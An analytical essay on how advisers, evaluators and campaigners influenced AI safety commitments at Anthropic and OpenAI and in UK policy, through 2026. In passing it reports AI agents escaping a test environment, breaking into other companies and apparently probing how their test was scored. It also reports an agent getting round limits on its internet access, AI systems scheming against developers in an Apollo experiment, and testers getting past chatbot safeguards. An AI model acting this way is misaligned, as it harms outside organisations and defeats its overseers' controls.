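On one point Anthropic was at first stricter than its advisers had suggested. It would loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. It widened this exception in the second version of its policy, in October 2024. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, explain that Anthropic could then lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

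### How scaling policies spread

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) claims that its own policy encouraged both companies to do this "within a few months", though DeepMind's framework came eight months after Anthropic's policy. METR had been consulting several parties, so the two companies may have heard the idea from METR directly. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* noted with approval that the British government was promoting it too. An evaluator, a competitor and a government were all recommending much the same thing, so it is hard to say whose example or advice persuaded the two companies.

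The practice spread much further at an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish policies of this kind before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each agreed to state what level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a system if it could not keep the risk below that level.

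The Seoul commitments were voluntary, and no government could punish a company for ignoring them. In early 2026, Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with the safety policies the commitments called for. By that count, at least 4 of the original 16 companies had not published one a year after the deadline.

Legislators later required some of what the companies had volunteered. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice require developers of frontier AI to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Karnofsky thinks this happened because policymakers care a lot about whether a rule would slow the industry, and find it much easier to require what companies already do. If he is right, advice given to one company in 2023 changed what legislators elsewhere considered practical. But he also says no law has come close to requiring ambitious protections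 or a pause.

One commenter in the online discussion *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* called Anthropic's policy a likely catalyst for most of this. The commenter also complained that Anthropic had presented the policy misleadingly, because it did not strictly require the company to pause and the company probably wouldn't.

### What changed inside Anthropic

Anthropic turned on its level 3 protections in May 2025 because, although it couldn't show that its newest system carried a high risk of helping novices make chemical or biological weapons, it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low.

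The main protection was a set of classifiers, which screen what users ask and what the system answers. Anthropic had to build them into its products, deal with customers whose harmless questions they blocked, rule on requests for exemptions, and get partner companies to run the same checks. These jobs fell to departments with different managers and other priorities. Karnofsky believes the departments would not have coordinated this work without something very much like the scaling policy.

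He has a stake in this account, having promoted the idea and then worked on it full-time. But he admits he isn't sure the classifiers deserved so much effort, and he worries that the focus on preventing theft of the model drew attention away from duller security improvements that would have protected the company more broadly.

By his account, staff made the effort because the company had publicly declared a goal, its leaders supported it, and missing it would be embarrassing. He thought the threat of a pause had little effect on them. An adviser may therefore get a company to do a good deal by persuading it to announce a target, even if nobody can enforce it.

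Anthropic did not meet all its targets. In 2023 it said it would write the measures for level 4 before it reached level 3, but Williams and Freund point out that it never clearly defined those measures. The online post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* accused the company of weakening its policy on the day in May 2025 when it announced the level 3 protections.

### What version 3.0 removed

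Anthropic published version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. The table follows Williams and Freund's comparison.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic stops if it can't put the required protections in place | No such commitment |
| Security against theft by states | A commitment by Anthropic at higher levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Future protections | Two levels ahead of current capabilities | The next level only |
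| AI that can automate AI research | Anthropic must argue in writing that it has made the risk acceptable | A similar argument, as a recommendation to the whole industry |
| Risk reports | Documents on particular systems | A report on overall risk every three to six months |
| Safety goals | No separate roadmap | A public roadmap that does not bind the company |

Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised to try to match a competitor's if they were more effective and cost about the same. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four revisions between version 3.0 and 8 July, compared with three in the two and a half years before version 3.0.

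Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, the tests had turned out ambiguous. Its systems passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful systems were available by the time the trial ended. Second, governments had done less than it hoped. Third, no single company could provide some of the protections it would need at higher levels. According to a RAND report it cited, the strictest standard of security is "currently not possible".

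Karnofsky also objected to the pressure that the promise to pause put on Anthropic's staff. If they declared that a system had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company would have to stop work at great cost, so he felt enormous pressure to find that systems had not crossed them. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls, but he expected the pressure to get worse. This resembles the problem in Crawford and Sobel's model of advice, because the people who ran the tests had a stake in the result, and the promise to pause had increased it.

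He also regretted how he had given the original advice. In 2023 he and METR worked out what it would take to make the risk low and proposed that as the target. He assumed the companies knew what they could achieve and would push back on the rest. He did not expect anyone to treat the result as a promise that was difficult to revise. If he had, he says, he would have argued for a far less ambitious design.

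Critics objected more to Anthropic breaking its earlier commitments than to the new policy itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi credited the company with announcing the change in advance, but argued that people had relied on the old commitments and that abandoning them would make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

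Karnofsky answers that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might. He accepts that the company was responsible for people thinking otherwise. His reading of the policy is fair, but it doesn't help people who took a job at Anthropic or held back criticism because of what employees told them, and who can't undo that now.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but later accepted most of it. They reasoned that Anthropic would never have paused alone, and that admitting this was better than leaving in place a promise it would break. They still worry that other companies will drop their own commitments without adding anything in return. They also think that a company that says it can't slow down alone should push harder for regulation.

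Competition is the simplest explanation for the timing. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive told Time that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon that threatened a $200 million contract. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that an unnamed source denied any connection between the dispute and the change. The denial is plausible, because Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the change for about a year.

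### The computing power that OpenAI promised its safety staff

A company's safety staff may know more than any outside evaluator, but they depend on its leaders for resources. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years.

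The promise covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, so the team's share would shrink as the company bought more. If OpenAI's total computing power tripled, for example, the same amount would be less than 7 percent of it. OpenAI also didn't say when within the four years the team would get the computing power, and it named nobody outside the company to check that the promise was kept.

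Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved their team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Jeremy Kahn then reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power and never came close to providing the promised 20 percent. OpenAI could have argued that it had until 2027 to keep the promise, but it had already dissolved the team.

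A few weeks later, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. They asked for protection from retaliation and complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). Employees who failed to persuade their managers in private therefore had few safe ways to ask anyone else for help.

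### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. A week after OpenAI disclosed this, employees of several AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, 28 July (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Sutskever, who by then had his own company.

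Probably fewer than one in five employees of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed, because the companies have grown since Wehner counted about 6,600 positions there and some of the signatories worked elsewhere. These are still large numbers for such small companies.

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that ever becomes necessary. Like Vannevar Bush in 1941, they asked for preparation before the harder decision had to be made.

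Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's view that progress may one day be so fast that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement". The letter was easy to endorse because it did not commit either company to slowing down. Anthropic had not signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

Amodei and Pachocki signed the letter themselves, so it is weak evidence that ordinary staff changed their leaders' minds. It may have been more useful to the leaders, who could now tell Washington that over a thousand of their own engineers and researchers agreed with them. They had reason to want the government involved. In February Karnofsky had argued that a voluntary slowdown among the leading companies would not be enough, because some companies not far behind would treat anyone else's pause as an opportunity.

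### Whether the 2026 pauses followed advice

OpenAI first paused training because of the break-in. Sam Altman said it had forced the pause and called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). People had advised developers to slow down for years without getting a pause. This pause can't be attributed to the letter either, because its signatories did not ask for one.

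Later pauses also came after incidents. Anthropic announced at the end of July that its systems had broken into three organisations during tests. It suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September OpenAI said it would stop most other work with its most capable systems. The Press Trust of India traced this to an agent that had got around limits on its internet access a few days earlier, while the Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer.

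On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). The pause was roughly what METR had recommended in 2023, and OpenAI might not have had such a threshold without the earlier advice. But the decision came less than three weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, when ignoring its own rules would have been especially hard to defend.

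Advice therefore seems to have affected what the companies did after something went wrong more than whether they stopped. The pauses were also short or partial, as far as the companies have described them. In February, Karnofsky predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a scaling policy, and a few weeks' interruption after a break-in doesn't contradict that prediction.

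### Evaluators inside the companies

OpenAI let METR investigate the July incident. METR's report, published on 26 August, concluded that the agents seemed to have mainly been trying to understand how their test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI and the research group Redwood Research also published reports that day.

Evaluators get this kind of access because they can do technical work that developers need. In 2023 ARC Evals knew how to test for self-replication, and Anthropic called its expertise "instrumental" in designing the company's evaluations. After the break-in, OpenAI also needed an account that its customers and the government would believe, and it could not easily provide one itself. This need gives a company a reason to accept some criticism, because people would soon stop believing an evaluator that only praised the company.

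Amodei had wanted more than voluntary access even before the incident. In June 2026 he called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties and for an agency that could block dangerous systems, as aviation regulators can ground aircraft (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). On 12 September he published another essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first proposal unilaterally, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

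The embedded evaluators went well beyond what Anthropic had offered in February. Version 3.0 required an outside reviewer to examine a risk report only in special cases, and none of Anthropic's systems qualified at the time. The company argued that no well-established organisations existed to do more. Williams and Freund replied that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to work with them.

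OpenAI's November agreements with four evaluators were the clearest result by December, though they offered less access than Altman had promised. His public promise probably still had some effect, since it would have been awkward for OpenAI to then give no evaluators access.

An evaluator inside a company has to be careful about what it publishes, because the company can end the arrangement, refuse to renew it or allow too little time for the work. The post on Anthropic's backpedalling cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Confidentiality terms may also require Apollo, one of the four evaluators at OpenAI, to leave out the details that would convince a sceptical reader.

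These limits make a favourable report hard to interpret. The evaluator may have found nothing wrong, may have had too little time to find problems, or may have softened its language to keep working with the company. An evaluator that publishes something damaging could lose the access it needs to check whether the company has fixed the problem. Apollo's two reports on OpenAI will be an early chance to see how much criticism gets published.

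## The advisers and company heads around Rishi Sunak, 2023

Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body that does much the same work as METR and Apollo Research. It came about because Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister from October 2022 to July 2024, changed his mind about AI policy. In March 2023 his government planned to leave AI to existing regulators. That November he hosted a summit on catastrophic risk and founded the institute. In between, he heard from investors, officials, researchers and the heads of three AI companies, and it is still unclear whose advice influenced him most.

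### March to November

The government's white paper of March 2023 proposed no new body for AI. Ministers wanted to divide the work among the regulators for human rights, health and safety, and competition, Asian Lite (2023) reported. The white paper described the possibility that AI might destroy humanity only as "high impact, low probability".

In April the government set up a Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million, mainly to build up Britain's own AI capability. The same month Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had put money into Anthropic, published an essay in the Financial Times. He warned that the race toward "God-like AI" could destroy humanity, and he urged governments and developers to slow it down.

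On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. The fullest account, TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), relies on two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting. After a polite discussion of the British economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by turning to the risks of AI. He invited them to a summit he had not yet announced, and each agreed to let the taskforce test his company's newest models before release.

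The UK government's statement that day, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), listed "existential threats" among the subjects discussed but still defended the white paper. Sunak was soon looking for ways to tighten it, according to RNA News' *Rishi Sunak races to tighten rules for AI*, while people in the industry called it out of date.

Sunak announced the summit in June. Matt Clifford, a start-up investor who was advising him on the taskforce, warned that AI might help people make deadly weapons within two years. He said in The Irish Times' *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) that "right now we don't" know how to control these models. Later that month the government chose Hogarth to lead the taskforce.

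In July two research groups, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Centre for the Governance of AI, worked with staff from DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft on a paper about regulating frontier AI. Its ideas included licensing the most powerful models. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience says in its own memo that it presented the paper in Downing Street to Sunak's special advisers on AI.

By September the government had renamed Hogarth's group the Frontier AI Taskforce and said the summit would deal only with frontier AI. The taskforce's new partners included the Center for AI Safety, which had organised a public statement on the risk of extinction, and ARC Evals, which was advising Anthropic on its first scaling policy.

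In October Sunak pressed other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm", Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*. A week later he told the Royal Society that a speech about AI's opportunities would have been easier (*UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's speech on AI*). He then described its dangers, but said Britain would not rush to regulate.

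The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They accepted that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sunak also turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth as chair.

### Who changed Sunak's mind

Sunak has publicly credited AI's "very pioneers" with raising the alarm, a phrase that could cover both company heads and academics. His advisers' private advice to him that spring is not public, so accounts of their influence depend mostly on timing and on who knew whom.

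The company heads probably did not start the change. If TIME's sources are right, Sunak raised the risks himself, before his visitors had warned him of any. The government had already committed the £100 million by then. However, TIME also reports that Sunak asked the three men why they had signed the statement comparing AI's dangers to pandemics and nuclear war, which the Center for AI Safety did not publish until 30 May, six days after the meeting. The men may have signed it before the meeting and told him, or TIME's sources may have misremembered the order of events.

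Hogarth's essay came out before the meeting and made the argument that Sunak later took up, but there is no public evidence that it persuaded him. Hogarth's appointment is better evidence of what Sunak already thought by June. Hogarth put more emphasis on safety once he arrived, although the government had already said in its May statement that the taskforce would work on it.

In June Clifford spoke in London to a conference of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and careers. He said most people in policy didn't know the arguments about AI risk, and he urged his listeners to join the government or go on secondment to it. He also cautioned that talk of apocalypse didn't usually persuade policymakers, which fits Himmelstein's finding that people discount advice very far from their own view.

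Two less prominent people may have mattered as much. Henry de Zoete, Sunak's AI adviser in Downing Street, had been digital director of the campaign to leave the European Union. The UK government's official biography, *Henry De Zoete*, credits him with leading the work on both the summit and the institute. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a doctoral student at Cambridge, became an AI policy adviser in the science department in April 2023. When he left the following year, Hogarth said he had done "an extraordinary amount" to make the institute happen, and Clifford praised him in similar terms (UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024)). People tend to be generous about departing colleagues, but this praise is more believable because Hogarth and Clifford could have claimed the credit themselves.

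Critics saw the influence of effective altruism in these events. Open Philanthropy and other donors close to the movement had funded three of the taskforce's four new partners. Open Philanthropy had also given a grant to Rajkumar's supervisor, David Krueger, who joined the taskforce as a researcher. The government denied that the movement was influencing its policy. These connections explain how the advisers got access, but they don't prove that Sunak would have decided differently without them.

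Haydn Belfield, an effective altruist at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, offered a simpler explanation. Groups like his had petitioned the government for years, and he wasn't sure they had become any better at it, but the world had changed. The foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, similarly called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity".

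The release of ChatGPT can explain why Sunak was alarmed in 2023 rather than 2021, but not why Britain was the first country to get the leading developers to agree to this kind of testing, since other leaders had seen ChatGPT too. The advisers probably had more influence on Britain's response than on Sunak's alarm, because someone in the government had to know that such tests were possible and who could run them.

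### Working out what the companies had promised

On 12 June Sunak announced that the three companies would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models. Officials had negotiated that wording without settling what it meant.

The government asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, which would have let officials examine a model far more closely than they could by chatting with it. The companies refused. Anyone with the weights can run the model, and the companies feared that giving them to one government would oblige them to give them to others too. British officials then found they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface and dropped the request. Some privately said that asking had been a mistake.

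But if the tests ran on a company's own computers, its staff might watch them and adjust the model to pass. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests and not to ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to enter classified information. To find out whether a model could help someone use a dangerous virus, testers could instead ask for equally advanced help with a harmless one.

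By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, including at least three unreleased frontier models. But it could not certify any of them as safe, and it often kept secret both its results and whether the companies had acted on them.

### The missing law

Sunak came to accept that the risks were serious, but he did not decide that they required a law. The Bletchley Declaration was not binding, and the companies' promises of access and the Seoul commitments of the following May were voluntary.

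The Labour Party went further before it won the July 2024 election, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Eighteen months later a member of the House of Lords complained that the government had produced neither a draft law nor the consultation it had promised (Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*). In April 2026 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, told Parliament that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated where people use them, and that the institute's job was to supply evidence (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

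The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 still contained no frontier AI bill. The next day Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would oppose a backbencher's bill to ban superintelligent AI but were exploring narrower measures. The campaign group ControlAI had been briefing lawmakers on the dangers for some time. In October Narayan, now in the Cabinet, promised stronger protections. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, replied that he had offered "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

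The institute may have made a law less likely. Officials preferred to stay on good terms with the companies rather than risk losing access to their models. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that such a relationship was hard to avoid under a voluntary system. A legal right to test would remove this problem, but the companies might stop cooperating while Parliament debated it. Labour also wanted AI companies to invest in Britain, so it had a reason to delay even without the institute.

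### A narrow circle

Just before the summit, the Institute for Government (2023), a think tank, noted complaints about the event's "narrow cast list" and gloomy focus on hypothetical risks. That week, experts on a panel at the Royal Society argued that talk of extinction was distracting from harms AI was already causing, Computer Weekly reported. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* similarly argues that fears about the future often diverted attention from enforcing laws that already applied to AI companies.

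Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* criticises politicians for treating chief executives as impartial experts although they had products to sell. Officials had outsourced so much technical work over the decades that they could not easily check what the executives told them. The article warns that this could lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit and against the public interest.

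Clifford disputed the first complaint. In evidence published by UK Parliament, he told MPs that the summit had also held sessions on bias, discrimination, electoral interference and misinformation, and that the organisers regarded all of these as part of safety. But bias did not get the same weight as catastrophic risk, which was the subject Sunak had personally raised with other governments and the one the taskforce had the staff to test for.

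It is harder to show that the companies shaped the rules in their own favour. They remained free from binding duties, but they already had that freedom under the March white paper, before Sunak met them. The licensing idea, which critics thought would protect the largest developers from smaller competitors, never became law. The companies had more influence on which risks the government discussed, though academics and campaigners were giving similar warnings.

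Sunak later became a senior adviser to Anthropic, which revived the question of whose interests he had served. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* noted that he had met the company once, at the May roundtable, and might have come across it at larger events. It found no suggestion that he had made any decision in office in expectation of the job.

The institute is the best reply to the critics who said officials depended on what companies told them. Before 2023 only the developers could test their models in this way. By May 2026 the institute had about 100 employees and had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Its staff needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips. Many of its experts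 came from the companies. Jade Leung, for example, took a large pay cut when she left OpenAI in October 2023 to become the institute's chief technology officer. These experts may share some of their former employers' assumptions, but they can now check companies' claims themselves.

### Why the institute outlasted Sunak

Sunak lost office eight months after the summit. Labour kept his institute and in February 2025 renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Parallel Parliament (2025)). The new name suited a government that wanted to promote AI as a source of growth, and the staff could continue much the same tests. Mint's *AI oversight* reports that the government granted the institute £240 million in 2025 and puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million.

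Closing the institute would have saved little money and broken up a team that Britain would have struggled to rehire. The institute had few powerful enemies, because it couldn't block a release or fine anyone, and developers could use its findings to fix their products. It also gave Britain something to offer abroad. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) argue in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that its early access to American models helps both national security and growth. The institute was the only body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for early testing that spring.

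The people also stayed involved under Labour. Clifford wrote an AI plan for the party, and when he left in July 2025 Leung replaced him as the prime minister's adviser while keeping her job at the institute (Markson (2025), in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). De Zoete returned to government in March 2026. In July Andy Burnham became prime minister and abolished the science department, the institute's parent, but the institute survived that too, and by September de Zoete was running it.

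Having an institute was not enough. The United States founded one at the same time but never gave it nearly as much money as Britain gave its own.

The British institute still depends on foreign companies and on the American government. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until it had reviewed them. By October the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns* attributes the reversal to lobbying by Narayan, though the White House may simply have finished its review.

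By the end of November the institute was itself advising Burnham, a prime minister who had shown little interest in AI. It wrote to him on 29 November, and the next day he told a committee of MPs that the institute believed AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He promised to chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", when Britain led the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He had also spoken to Amodei and Hassabis that weekend, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

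A cyberattack had disrupted Britain's welfare department the week before, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes a commentator who thought it took both the attack and the letter to get his attention. The attack helps explain why he acted that week, but fear of stolen data or failing benefit payments would not by itself have led him to warn about AI that improves itself without human direction. That part of his message more likely came from the institute or the company heads.

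## Briefing many legislators or a few officials, 2024–2026

The AI Security Institute could write directly to Burnham in November 2026 because it was part of his government. Campaigners outside government have to choose whom to approach. ControlAI, a British non-profit, wants governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI powerful enough to escape human control. It has briefed well over 100 legislators and asked each to take a public position. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) works mainly through private notes to a few officials. Most of the evidence about the two groups' results comes from their own staff or people close to them.

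### How ControlAI won its meetings

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began its briefings in September 2024. Leticia García Martínez, who leads this work, first looked for lawmakers with an interest in AI, but this was slow and reached few people. She then emailed lawmakers who had shown no interest in it, and more agreed to meet than she expected. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), she recommends following up relentlessly, because a lawmaker who doesn't answer may just have too much email. At the end of each meeting, she tried to ask which colleagues might also be interested.

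ControlAI offered a 45-minute briefing. British MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom deal mostly with constituents' problems, so hardly anyone in their offices had time to study AI. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 percent of the lawmakers she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. Several people said they usually heard from technology companies about AI's benefits.

García Martínez opened by showing lawmakers the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction and its signatories, including Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, because she thought she lacked the standing to convince anyone herself that AI might cause human extinction. If lawmakers suspected the chief executives of exaggerating to attract investors, she pointed to the scientists who had signed, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to speak about the risks. This was probably a good choice, because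 people in experiments give much more weight to advisers with credentials.

She then explained that developers train AI systems instead of writing them line by line, and don't fully understand the result. She compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that they are safe before anyone uses them. She also described an experiment by Apollo Research in which AI systems schemed against their developers. She kept the arguments simple because lawmakers would have to repeat them to constituents and colleagues.

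At the end she asked them to sign a statement. It cites the warnings about extinction, describes superintelligence as a danger to national and global security, and calls for the government to deliver the binding regulation it had promised. Parliamentary staff had told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it. By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers ControlAI had met had signed.

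By February 2026 García Martínez had held 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them with lawmakers in person. About 42 percent were with the House of Commons, 35 percent with the House of Lords and the rest with the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI also uses the method abroad, where it can tell politicians that dozens of British lawmakers have already signed. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, discusses a similar, earlier effort in Washington in 2023, when one advocate had 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in two months.

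### How fast support grew

García Martínez says in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the first ten signatures were the hardest to get. Support then grew steadily to 40 or 50. After that, signatories began introducing their colleagues, and the message spread "faster and faster".

The numbers fit this description in 2025 but not in 2026. By May 2025, ControlAI had briefed about 70 lawmakers, and a third of them, about 24, had signed. The number of signatures passed 100 in December, a gain of roughly 11 a month. It reached 125 on 5 May 2026, a gain of about 5 a month. ControlAI may have already won over the lawmakers who were easiest to persuade, or its staff may have moved on to drafting legislation.

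lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, compares the campaign with eight others in Britain. The article is not independent. Its authors belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. The table shows ControlAI and three of the other campaigns.

| Campaign | What lawmakers backed | Support | Time | Staff working on Parliament |
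|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | A statement on superintelligence | 125 lawmakers, 93 of them at Westminster | 16 months | About 3 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 192 MPs and 54 peers | About 5½ years | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on the European Union | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 3–5 |
| The Big Ask | A motion on climate law | 412 MPs | 3½ years | 10–20 |

The authors rank ControlAI at or near the top for speed. But the 93 Westminster signatories were split almost evenly between the two houses, so only about 46 were MPs. The People's Pledge recruited roughly twice as many MPs in less time. The 16-month count also starts in December 2024, although García Martínez says she began briefing in September.

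Unlike ControlAI, the People's Pledge had a wealthy chairman, a sympathetic press and a cause that every MP already knew. By 2024, few British politicians had ever discussed superintelligence. ControlAI's staff of three still persuaded about half of the uncommitted lawmakers they met to sign a statement about extinction, which is impressive even if other campaigns grew faster.

The Big Ask, a Friends of the Earth campaign, is the most useful comparison because it resulted in the Climate Change Act of 2008. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs in support. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails by May 2026, which according to the article produced only 5 to 10 signatures.

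### What Parliament and the government did

By December 2025 some MPs were calling for a ban on superintelligence. In January the House of Lords discussed the threat in two debates, one specifically about an international moratorium. In February Lord Hunt argued for a moratorium in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. Campaigners outside ControlAI also influenced these debates. According to Westminster Brief, the MP who opened the Commons debate on AI safety in December thanked two people for helping him prepare, both from PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier AI development.

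ControlAI then moved from statements to legislation. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed its statement, proposed an amendment to a government cyber security bill. The amendment would have let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft it, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar "kill switch" in the Lords, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

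On 8 September, Sobel introduced a separate bill to ban superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that ControlAI drafted it. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage British security by overpowering or evading the authorities. Because developers might otherwise discover this ability only after building such a system, the bill would also have the government monitor and restrict the "precursors", meaning whatever developers could use to build one (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026).

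Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. The government answered that the bill was not the right approach (Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026)). It also rejected the kill switch, saying that blocking models in Britain wouldn't stop anyone from developing or misusing them elsewhere (LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026)).

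Parliament scheduled the next debate on Sobel's bill for 13 November. Backbenchers' bills rarely become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave this one little chance without the government's support. In October the government proposed its own, milder amendment to the cyber security bill. The amendment would help officials learn how security incidents involving AI happen and how to prevent them (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

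ControlAI clearly influenced the bill it wrote, but its influence on the government is much less certain. Burnham's promise in late November to seek an international agreement matched what the 70 lawmakers had asked for, but his institute's warning and that month's cyberattack may explain it just as well.

Events also helped ControlAI get attention. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and in September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that Coxon had made lawmakers around the world wake up to the threat. The earlier briefings may have mattered most because they meant that some MPs already knew the subject and had a bill ready when these events happened.

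### CeSIA's private notes

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie co-founded CeSIA after working on technical AI safety. In *The invisible side of AI governance* (2026), he says that about 70 percent of CeSIA's work consists of private memos and letters that outsiders don't see, each written for a single policymaker.

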